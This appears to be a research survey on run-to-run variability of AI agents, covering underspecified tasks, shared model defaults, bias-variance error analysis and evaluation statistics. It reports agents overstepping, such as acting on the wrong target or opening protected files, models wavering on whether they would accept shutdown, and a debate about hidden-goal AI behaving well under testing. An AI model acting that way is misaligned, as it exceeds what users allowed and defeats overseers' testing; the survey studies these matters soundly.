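None of these averages measures variation between runs, but the three repetitions do, at least for success and failure. Let M be the share of cases in which the three runs had mixed results, and p̄ the average success rate. If a particular combination of task, model and scaffold succeeds with probability p, its chance of mixed results in three runs is 3p(1 − p). The share of the total variance in success that comes from differences between identical runs is therefore

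$$\frac{M}{3\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

Applied to the published figures, the formula gives the last column of this table.

| Version of the task | Average success | Mixed results | Variance between identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | 18.0% | 33% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 28.9% | 51% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 20.4% | 62% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 28.7% | 48% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 27.1% | 58% |
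| Restrictions ambiguous | 33.7% | 19.8% | 30% |
| Restrictions missing | 0% | 0% | none |

With complete instructions, two-thirds of the variance in success comes from stable differences between tasks, models and scaffolds. When goals or context are unclear, about half or more comes from differences between repeated runs of the same task, model and scaffold, consistent with the hypothesis. Ambiguous restrictions do not increase this share. When restrictions are missing, every run fails, so success does not vary at all.

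That last result shows how leaving a task open can produce uniform behaviour, but the wording of the tasks probably contributed. The complete version of a meeting-scheduling task forbids the agent to open certain protected files. The version without restrictions drops the ban and also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that opens the files is following a suggestion as well as deciding something the task left open.

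Scoring runs only as successes or failures can also hide different readings of a task. In the line-count task from the first section, an agent might answer the vaguer request with a word count in one run, a list of topics in another and a paragraph of prose in a third, and AM-Bench would record three failures. The table may therefore understate how much the agents' readings varied.

### Guessing the target

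Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, varied the wording of instructions more finely. They built 69 families of DevOps tasks (building and running software), such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release. Each family has 32 prompts, which combine four levels of clarity about the action, four about its target, and two levels of how much damage a mistake could do. The system and the correct action are the same for all 32. Five combinations of model and scaffold worked on these tasks without a person approving each step.

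As the target became less clear, the share of runs in which agents acted fell only from 70.9% to 59.5%. But when they did act, the share of runs in which they did the right thing and nothing else fell from 67.9% to 8.6%. Vagueness about the action lowered that share less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. The possible damage made almost no difference to whether an agent acted.

Across the five combinations, agents acted on the wrong object or went further than necessary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's headline range of 55.8% to 67.8% is higher because it excludes runs where the agent did nothing.

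These results show that agents guess, but not whether they make the same guess each time. An agent told to delete "the old one" might pick the oldest branch in every run, or a different branch in each. The rate of wrong targets could be the same either way, and the paper doesn't report how often an agent picks the same target when it is given the same prompt again. The difference would matter to an overseer, because one test could reveal a guess the agent always makes but might miss one that changes from run to run.

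An agent can ask for clarification instead of guessing. Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but not steadily more often as the action became vaguer. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the rate of asking rose from 30.2% to 63.1% over the first three levels of vagueness about the action, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. They suggest that when the target is unclear, the agent has a list of candidates to ask about, but when the action is very vague, it has nothing specific to ask.

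Models differ greatly in how often they ask. In the same scaffold, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. The scaffold also matters. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but 10.5% in OpenCode, another coding scaffold.

### The same wrong reading in every run

Semantic collapse is the main evidence against a simple link between how open a task is and how much agents vary. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on the coding benchmarks MBPP (beginners' exercises), HumanEval (small functions) and LiveCodeBench (competition problems). Each model wrote ten programs per task at temperature 0.8, and a task counts as collapsed, as in the first section, if all ten behave identically. The researchers called the collapse detrimental if none of the ten passed the benchmark's tests.

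The table gives the share of tasks with detrimental collapse under the original descriptions and under altered ones. For MBPP, the alterations made each description ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

| Benchmark | Original descriptions | Altered descriptions | Change, by model and type of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 10–16% | 23–55% | 1.45 to 5.53 times as many |
| HumanEval | from just over 3% | 11% for GPT-4.1-mini | 1.07 to 3.67 times as many |
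| LiveCodeBench | 18–32% | about the same | 0.92 to 1.00 times as many |

On MBPP, leaving more of the task open often made the models consistently wrong. The effect was smaller on the other two benchmarks, perhaps because their descriptions include sample inputs and outputs. A programmer can often work out the intended behaviour from these samples even when the wording is unclear.

The hypothesis still holds on average. The chance that two programs for the same task give different outputs on a random test input was 2.79 times as high with the altered descriptions. The average can rise this much even when many tasks show no variation, because the other tasks vary a great deal.

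Some of the detrimental collapses are reasonable answers. One MBPP exercise asks for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest whole number. A competent judge who saw only the description might well accept Claude's reading. It counts as wrong because the exercise's author intended something else, which Claude could not have learned by reading the description more carefully.

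Ten programs can also miss a rarer interpretation. If a model chooses another interpretation 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that it won't appear in ten attempts. With 25 attempts, the share of altered MBPP tasks that looked collapsed fell from a range of 50.3–73.0% to 23.8–61.6%. The largest drop, from 73.0% to 23.8%, was for Qwen3-32B on the ambiguous exercises. On many tasks that look collapsed, then, the model strongly favors one interpretation but occasionally chooses another.

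The study covers models that write a short program in one go. An agent that can read other files might find the intended meaning there, or the files might give its runs more ways to differ.

### When both options are acceptable

The altered exercises all had a hidden right answer. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, instead tested choices with two acceptable answers. They asked four coding agents, two with Claude models and two with OpenAI models, to add a feature to a small web application. The feature left one implementation choice open, and hidden tests accepted either option. For example, the program could return a task's ID as the number 1 or the text "1".

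The researchers used six such pairs. When the existing code contained no relevant examples, all four agents favoured the same option in every pair, each choosing it in more than half of its runs. For the ID, they favoured the number. Models from two companies shared these defaults, although the task didn't require them to.

The surrounding code could reverse these defaults. When all the existing examples used the option the agents didn't favour, the agents followed the examples in 359 of 360 runs. This was partly because the task description told them to follow the conventions of the existing code. But the agents had to decide which code set the convention, and small details influenced them. Three examples led to 96% adoption when they were in files for the same kind of record, but only 4% when they were in files for a related kind. In some settings, moving an example to another file changed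 adoption from 0% to 100%.

An overseer who repeated the task in any one of those settings would see the agent make the same choice every time. But the choice would depend on which file held an example, so an edit that nobody thought important could reverse it.

### Similar answers to open-ended prompts

Creative requests leave far more open than a choice between two formats. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model at temperature 1. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 for identical texts.

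For the 25 models in the main analysis, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

A similarity of 0.8 is far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues report for answers to randomly paired prompts, but some of that gap arises because answers to the same prompt share a subject and a format, whatever ideas they express. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity between answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20%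 to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

The original result shrinks under this comparison but doesn't disappear. Schaeffer and colleagues found almost the same average similarity for metaphors, 0.805, with 15 newer models. In the original data, pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

Counting ideas directly avoids having to interpret a similarity score. Of 750 metaphors for time from the newer models, 80.5% used a river, and the rest were spread across many rarer images, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Among the 617 answers that offered only one metaphor, the share was 85.1%, so two of them picked at random would both use a river 72% of the time. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so it makes the models look more uniform than most of the other topics would.

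People might also converge on a river, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time, but neither study has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from online workers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Repeating a creative request can also be useful, because one model's answers to the same prompt differ. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10.56% to 33.70% of the variance in creative output to these differences, and 40.94% to 51.25% to the choice of model.

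The strong defaults are consistent with training concentrating probability on a few options, but they don't prove it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that similar training data, or training on text from other models, could explain why different models agree. Researchers would have to compare the same model before and after each stage of training to find out which stage is responsible.

### What decides between spread, a default and a question

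Agents' choices are most likely to vary when the model has no strong preference or the task leaves many choices open. The variation also depends heavily on the model. In the stock-market study, Claude agents split over the meaning of "volume", while nearly all the Codex agents agreed. Giving agents more information usually reduces this variation, as it did in the reproduction test with five levels of information.

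Agents choose a default when their training or surroundings strongly favour one option, whether or not the user wants it. The surroundings can influence an agent as much as the request does, as the web application's existing code did. If every old report in the manager's company used 30 days, the agent would probably use 30 days too, and nobody could tell from its consistency whether the manager preferred 90.

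Agents are most likely to ask a question when they can tell what is missing and both the model and the scaffold make asking easy. In AM-Bench, agents asked in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing but in only 4.9% when the restrictions were missing. An agent can see that it has no goal, but it may have no reason to suspect a restriction that nobody mentioned.

None of these studies isolates the effect of openness. Zhu and colleagues come close by using equally acceptable options, but every choice has exactly two options. The altered coding exercises and AM-Bench's tasks each have one intended answer, however vague the wording. *BBOWP-Bench* (2026), which asks models to turn written problems into a form that optimisation software can solve, does vary how much information the descriptions give, across three levels. On one task, the standard deviation of GPT-5.2's scores rose from 0.0 with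 the most informative description to 0.287 and 0.280 with the other two. But this check covered three tasks with three attempts each, and it measured the quality of the answers rather than which option the model chose.

*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) is a plan for a study of which software library coding agents choose when their instructions tell them to use an existing one without naming it. The study would measure how often the agents pick their favourite library and whether that favourite stays the same across tools and programming languages. This would show the agents' defaults, but not how their choices change as a task becomes more open.

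The missing experiment would vary only the number of acceptable solutions. Researchers could give an agent one database and one question, with a company guideline that permits one, two, five or ten definitions of "active". Experts would first confirm that the permitted definitions are equally good and equally easy to apply. The agent would then run perhaps 100 times at each level, and the researchers would record which definition it used, whether it asked for clarification, and whether it passed. If agreement fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of permitted definitions, that number would be determining how much the agent varies. If agreement stayed near 90% at every level above one, the model's default choice of definition would be determining it. Repeating the experiment with the same model before and after its final training would test whether that training creates the default.

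## Do longer tasks and more capable models bring more variation?

An agent's errors usually vary more from run to run when it reasons longer or takes more steps, although nobody has shown that the length itself causes the increase. Larger and newer models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors are more consistent on some tasks and less consistent on others.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

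An agent can be wrong in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Statisticians separate the two by splitting the average squared error. If y is the right answer and f is the agent's answer on a particular run, then over many runs

$$\underbrace{E\left[(f-y)^2\right]}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{\left(E[f]-y\right)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{E\left[(f-E[f])^2\right]}_{\text{variance}}$$

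The squared bias measures how far the agent's average answer is from the right one, and the variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a company has 5,000 customers. An agent that reports 5,100 on every run has an average squared error of 10,000, all of it squared bias, so its error incoherence is 0. An agent that reports 4,900 on half its runs and 5,100 on the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it is variance, so its error incoherence is 1.

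Many tasks are scored only as success or failure. If a success counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and p is the chance of success, then the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and their sum is 1 − p. Error incoherence on a single task is the variance divided by this sum, which equals p, the success rate. The table compares two agents, each with the same chance of success on every task.

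| Success rate | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The two agents vary equally, but the better one has four times the error incoherence because it has so little steady error. Error incoherence can therefore rise without an agent becoming more variable.

### The Hot Mess of AI

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this decomposition to ask how very capable AI systems are likely to fail. Failures would show up as bias if a system consistently pursued a goal nobody intended, and as variance if it were a "hot mess" whose actions served no particular goal.

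The research was done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and tested models from the summer of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), repaired software in SWE-Bench, and answered questions such as whether they would accept being switched off. On one question about being disconnected, picked as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every run.

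Hägele and colleagues had each model attempt each question at least 30 times. They then grouped the questions by how long the model reasoned on average, or by how many actions it took in SWE-Bench, and calculated error incoherence for each group. Incoherence rose with length on every benchmark, which they call their most robust finding.

The SWE-Bench result is the most relevant to agents. The researchers scored each automatic test separately as pass or fail, so the formula from the table applies. Error incoherence rose on longer tasks, whereas it would have fallen if longer tasks merely lowered the chance of passing each test, so the rise isn't an artifact of how error incoherence is calculated.

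The other results are less clear-cut. On GPQA and MMLU, each model was given ten different sets of worked examples and answered three times with each set, so some of the measured variance comes from changes in the prompt rather than run-to-run inconsistency. For the multiple-choice questions about the models' own attitudes, the published charts leave out question sets with no noticeable trend.

#### Why would long runs vary more?

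Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance accumulates over a run unless something corrects it, but they didn't test a mechanism. Steady errors also accumulate, and can do so faster. Suppose every step adds a steady error of 1 unit and an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 units.

| Steps | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 99% |
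| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |

Under these assumptions, long runs would be less incoherent, because the random errors partly cancel out while the steady ones don't. Accumulation alone therefore can't explain the finding. A better candidate is an early random choice that affects everything after it, such as whether to define an active customer by 30 or 90 days. The effect of such a choice can grow with the length of the run, as a steady error does. That would fit the coding runs in which Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found the first difference within the opening 1% of the trajectory.

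### Is length standing in for difficulty?

Models reason longer on questions they find hard, so the sorted groups differ in difficulty as well as length. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each question's runs at the median length and compared the error incoherence of the longer and shorter halves. The longer half was substantially more incoherent on both GPQA and SWE-Bench, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

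This comparison rules out the explanation that some questions are harder than others, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model's errors more varied. A question might have one tempting wrong answer that takes two lines to justify and three others that take a page each. Short runs would then make the same mistake and long runs would make different ones, whichever model was answering. An early mistake may also make a run longer, in which case the length didn't cause the error.

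The closest thing to a causal test of whether length itself produces the variation is to raise the reasoning budget, a setting that makes a model think for longer. A larger budget improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Error incoherence should have increased if length were the cause. So a model seems to choose longer reasoning when it is having trouble, and extra length that a developer asks for may help it correct itself. The companies don't publish how their budgets work, though, so the setting may change more than the length.

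The two halves were equally accurate, so on this evidence a reviewer can expect an unusually long run to be right about as often as a short run on the same task.

### What happens as models get larger?

The researchers compared Qwen3 models, which share a design and have up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On the easiest questions, their errors were also less incoherent. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but the trend was noisy.

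The rise on hard questions occurred because variance fell much more slowly with model size on those questions, while squared bias fell at about the same rate in every group. Two other open families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, gave broadly similar results, except that Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted error incoherence much better than model size did.

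#### The synthetic optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also built a small experiment in which they knew the goal exactly. They trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate an optimizer, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function by taking small steps downhill. The function was

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\mathsf T}A(x-b)$$

where x is the current position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A makes the slope up to 50 times as steep in some directions as in others. A model received its position as a string of digits and wrote out the next step in the same form. The researchers started it from 4,096 different points and let it take 2,048 steps from each.

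Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, and their squared bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

However, each model ran only once from each starting point, at temperature 0, so the variance measures how much the end points differed between starts. Repeating a run from the same start would produce the same path, apart from rounding effects. Critics also pointed out that the smallest models missed the target because they couldn't follow the path, rather than because they aimed at a different one.

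The paper's remaining evidence on intelligence is a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions, and the others ranked these by intelligence or by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are based on impressions, so they are weak evidence about whether an agent behaves the same way from run to run.

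### The dispute over "incoherence"

The word "incoherence" drew criticism when the paper came out. In ordinary use, an incoherent agent contradicts itself or loses track of its plan, but the measure covers only whether errors match from one run to the next. An agent could score high by following a different sensible plan in each run, while a broken program that always printed the same wrong answer would score 0.

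Hägele and colleagues accepted this point and revised both the paper and their blog post about it. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". The post defines the measure as the share of error that comes from variance and explains that this is separate from how often a model fails.

Critics also objected that a share does not measure size. A model that almost never fails can have a very high error incoherence, as the agent with the 80% success rate partly illustrates. The researchers replied that they wanted to study the composition of errors, and that both parts normally shrink as models improve. The composition of errors is a legitimate subject, but an overseer who wants to know how much an agent will vary needs the variance itself.

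The sharpest disagreement was over what the results imply for future AI. Hägele and colleagues infer that failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. Critics answered that an AI with a hidden goal would behave well during testing, so its few visible errors would look random. The researchers replied that such an AI would consistently reach the wrong outcome, which counts as bias. This is right when the AI acts on its goal, but a test that gives it no reason to would record no bias. A set of science questions and software repairs may well be such a test.

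The revised post describes an "inconsistent relationship between model intelligence and error incoherence", which fits the results better than a caption further down the post that still describes larger systems as "often more incoherent in their errors". The researchers also warn that AI might coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that its training had rewarded, so they don't treat bias as a solved problem.

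### Why the measure needs a single target

Bias is the distance from a target, so the measure works only if there is one right answer. The manager's request for the number of active customers has two right answers, 4,200 and 6,100. Suppose an agent gives each answer on half its runs, and the grader's answer key lists only 4,200.

To apply the decomposition to answers that are categories, write 4,200 as the pair (1, 0) and 6,100 as (0, 1). The agent's average answer is (0.5, 0.5), which gives

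$$\text{squared bias}=(0.5-1)^2+(0.5-0)^2=0.5$$

Each answer is also at a squared distance of 0.5 from that average, so the variance is 0.5. The total error is 1 and the error incoherence is 0.5, even though every run was acceptable.

| Agent's answers | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4,200 | 0 | 0 | Undefined (no error) |
| Half 4,200, half 6,100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
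| Always 6,100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the answer key were 6,100, the first and last rows would swap scores. An agent that always gives 6,100 would be scored as perfect instead of systematically wrong, even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

Accepting both answers would give every agent in the table an error of 0, and the measure would be undefined because it divides by the error. Some tasks also require variation. An agent that picks invoices for a spot check should pick different ones each time, and any fixed target would count most of its picks as errors.

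Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs well-defined targets. When they removed the multiple-choice options from the AI safety questions, they stopped calculating bias and reported only how much the answers' embeddings varied. That variation also tended to grow with the length of reasoning. Of their results, this one comes closest to underdetermined tasks, but the measure can't distinguish a change of opinion from a change of wording.

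### Accurate models can repeat their mistakes

Comparisons between models from different companies suggest that better models are more consistent. *Consistency Amplifies* (2026) ran several models five times on each of ten software repairs, and the more consistent models were also more accurate. But a consistent model could misread a task the same way in every run. For example, the correct repair to Astropy, an astronomy software library, was to remove an automatic data conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that it would be removed in future, so all five repairs failed.

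Ten tasks are too few to establish how accuracy and consistency are related. If a model's five runs on a task always end the same way, its 50 runs amount to ten independent results. At a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is then about 31 percentage points.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a similar pattern in how agents act. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of four models, averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions per task, while Llama 3.1 70B averaged the most, at 4.2. Models were right 82% to 87% of the time on tasks where they used at most two sequences, compared with 41% to 65% on tasks where they used four or more.

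Difficulty explains part of that gap, since a hard task can produce both more sequences and more failures. On easy tasks alone, the gap in accuracy was 16.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 11.2 for Llama, 6.8 for GPT-5 and almost zero for Claude, which got nearly all of them right.

Rabanser and colleagues, however, found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. None of these comparisons isolates capability. Claude and Llama come from different companies and differ in training data and age as well as accuracy, while the Qwen3 models differ mainly in size.

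#### When a newer version replaces an older one

Successive model versions from the same company make a somewhat cleaner comparison. In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, de la Gueronniere (2026) describes a test by Toloka, a data vendor. Toloka ran 18 models on about 1,000 simulated business tasks, mostly five times each, and compared the final database from each run with an expert's answer, field by field.

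New versions solved every time 16% to 49% of the tasks that the old version solved only sometimes, and 1% to 7% of those it had always failed. De la Gueronniere concludes that upgrades fix intermittent failures but leave consistent ones. This suggests that variance falls before bias, the opposite of what happened with the synthetic optimizer.

However, the comparison is biased towards that conclusion. A task solved in four runs out of five needs a much smaller improvement to reach five than a task never solved. And if a new version solves a task three times out of five that was never solved before, de la Gueronniere's figures still include it as a surviving failure, even though its results now vary more.

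The stronger models also tended to fail in the same way each time. In about 74% of the tasks that a GPT or Claude model failed more than once but not always, every failing run had the same wrong value in the same field. For the weaker open models, the figure was nearer 50%. In one case, GPT-5.5 paid a guest the same $313 refund in all five runs, but correctly recorded it as a full refund in three and wrongly as a partial one in two.

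In that case, the two failing runs could hardly have disagreed, because the agent was choosing between two labels. The contrast between strong and weak models may also be partly due to the number of failures. Suppose any model has an 86% chance of making its usual mistake in a failing run. Two failing runs would then both contain it 74% of the time, but four would all contain it only 55% of the time. Weaker models probably fail more often on the tasks they sometimes solve, so their failures are more likely to include one that differs.

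### Evidence from later in 2026

Newer models still vary from run to run, but few studies have enough runs to rank them by consistency. *EvoWeb* (2026) asks coding agents to extend a web application through ten successive requests, with up to 20 turns for each. Over three full evaluations, Claude Fable 5's overall grade had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. With only three evaluations, a 95% interval for Fable 5's true standard deviation is about 0.003 to 0.03, so it may be no more consistent than the other two.

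A model's overall score can also stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) evaluated the mid-range model GLM-5.1 five times, and its overall score had a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. Yet of the 32 test cases, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and got mixed results on the other 16. The researchers had chosen a mid-range model partly because it would show such variation, so half isn't a typical share for stronger models.

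*When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that the best of four runs beat the average of four in all 76 combinations of model and scaffold it tested. This shows only that no combination performed identically in all four runs, since the best of several different scores always exceeds their average. The size of the gap is more informative, and it clearly depends on the kind of task. The median gap was about 14 percentage points larger on VitaBench, a customer-service benchmark, than on the benchmark with the smallest gap.

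The effect of task difficulty on variation is not clear-cut. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code three times on planning and optimisation problems at three levels of difficulty.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Solved at least once | Solved every time | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 18 | 7 | 11 (34%) |
| Medium | 41 | 18 | 6 | 12 (29%) |
| Hard | 34 | 11 | 1 | 10 (29%) |

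The share of tasks with mixed results hardly differs between easy and hard tasks. But among the tasks that the agent solved at least once, it solved 39% of the easy ones every time, compared with 9% of the hard ones. A single success on a hard task is therefore much weaker evidence that the agent can repeat it than a single success on an easy task.

Other studies also find no general relationship between difficulty and consistency. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026), the leading systems behaved about equally consistently on easy, medium and hard tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency on GAIA rose steadily with difficulty for some models and fell steadily for others. For most models, though, costs varied more on the harder questions. Gemini and many Claude models also took far more actions on those questions.

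On very long tasks, the type of work may affect variation more than its length does. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve machine-learning systems for scientific problems, with four separate runs on each of six benchmarks. Gains from ordinary engineering were nearly the same size in every run. On Mars-Bench, for instance, every run found the large improvement from starting with a stronger base model. Gains that depended on a new scientific insight varied more between runs.

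## How many runs does an evaluation need?

The number depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A few runs per task are usually enough to estimate an average score, and after that, adding tasks helps more than adding runs. Detecting that one coding agent scores one percentage point higher than another can take 36 runs of the whole benchmark for each agent. An evaluator needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs.

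### The precision of an average score

A benchmark score is uncertain because the benchmark contains only some of the tasks the agent might face, and because the agent might have done better or worse on each task in another run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger population and adds up the two kinds of uncertainty.

Let B be the variance between tasks, meaning how much the agent's chance of success differs from one task to the next. Let W be the variance within tasks, meaning how much the result varies between runs of the same task, averaged over all tasks. If the agent's chance of success on a task is p, that task contributes p(1 − p) to the average. Running each task K times and averaging the results divides W by K but leaves B unchanged. Averaging over n independent tasks then divides everything by n:

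$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{B+W/K}{n}$$

SE is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. Suppose a company tests an agent on 100 tasks, and both variances are 0.10. An agent that succeeds about 72% of the time could have these values.

| Runs per task | Standard error for all tasks of this kind | Standard error for these 100 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 points | 3.2 points |
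| 2 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Unlimited | 3.2 | 0 |

The middle column never falls below 3.2 points, because repeating the same 100 tasks can't show how the agent would do on other tasks. The right-hand column leaves out B, so it suits a company that cares only about these tasks, perhaps because they are the forms its agent fills in every day.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, calls the two quantities "generalized accuracy" and "benchmark accuracy", and notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Many evaluators publish scores without specifying which of the two they are estimating.

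If the company can afford 500 runs, it gets a more precise estimate for all tasks of this kind by running 500 tasks once (a standard error of 2.0 points) than by running 100 tasks five times (3.5 points). Repeating tasks is a better use of the budget only when the company has no more tasks to add.

A common mistake is to treat five runs on each of 100 tasks as 500 separate tasks, which also gives 2.0 points. Miller warns against this because several answers to one question aren't independent draws. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends a formula that makes this mistake, although the paper later gives the same warning and its own confidence intervals are wide enough to be free of the error.

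Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem either, even when it makes the runs repeatable. Miller's example is a set of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so W falls to 0 but B rises to 1/4. The total for a single run is 1/4 at both temperatures. Repeating the runs can reduce that total by up to two-thirds at temperature 1, but doesn't reduce it at temperature 0.

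### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which Mustahsan and colleagues borrow from psychology and medicine, is the share of the variance that lies between tasks:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{B}{B+W}$$

The ICC is 1 for an agent that always solves the same tasks and always fails the rest, and 0 for an agent with the same chance of success on every task. The company's agent, with both variances at 0.10, has an ICC of 0.5.

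Two benchmarks with the same average score can differ in how much of the variance comes from repeated runs of a question and how much comes from differences between questions. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Repeated runs of the same question gave more consistent results on the table benchmark, but its results varied more from question to question.

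Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The table shows their results for the 26 hardest questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | ICC | Variance between questions | Variance within questions | Standard deviation of a single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
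| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.019 | 0.044 | 4.1 points |
| GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.160 | 0.094 | 6.0 points |

GPT-5's results vary more than twice as much as GPT-4o's between runs of the same question, yet Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from the ICC that GPT-5 is much more consistent. GPT-4o has a low ICC because it fails nearly every question, so its results differ little from one question to another. To estimate how much a score may change on the next run, an evaluator needs the variance within questions, which Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting.

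They also propose that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too, but this isn't true in general. If an agent's chance of success rose from 50% to 99% on every task, the improvement would be obvious, but its ICC would be 0 before and after. Whether a gain is trustworthy depends on its size relative to its standard error.

Their advice on how many runs an ICC needs, 8 to 16 for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex ones, also deserves some caution. GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest questions fell steadily from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64. They attribute this to regression to the mean, but most of the fall comes from their formula, which estimates the variance between questions as the variance of the questions' average scores. With K runs per question, that figure includes an extra W/K of noise, where W is the variance between runs of the same question.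 Subtracting the noise would remove most of the drift, though an estimate from two runs would still be imprecise.

### Detecting a small improvement

Developers often want to know whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. If the score for one pass through the benchmark has a standard deviation σ, the number of passes each version needs to reveal a true gain of δ is

$$K=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

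The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it exists. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points for their coding agents. At that level, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. On their 500-task benchmark, 36 passes are 18,000 runs per agent, so few researchers will establish a 1-point gain this way.

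Even those 18,000 runs would establish the gain only for these 500 tasks. To claim that the new version is better at tasks of this kind, a developer also has to allow for the choice of tasks. Miller's formula for the smallest detectable difference, with the same two error rates and K runs per task for both agents, is

$$\delta=2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+(W_1+W_2)/K}{n}}$$

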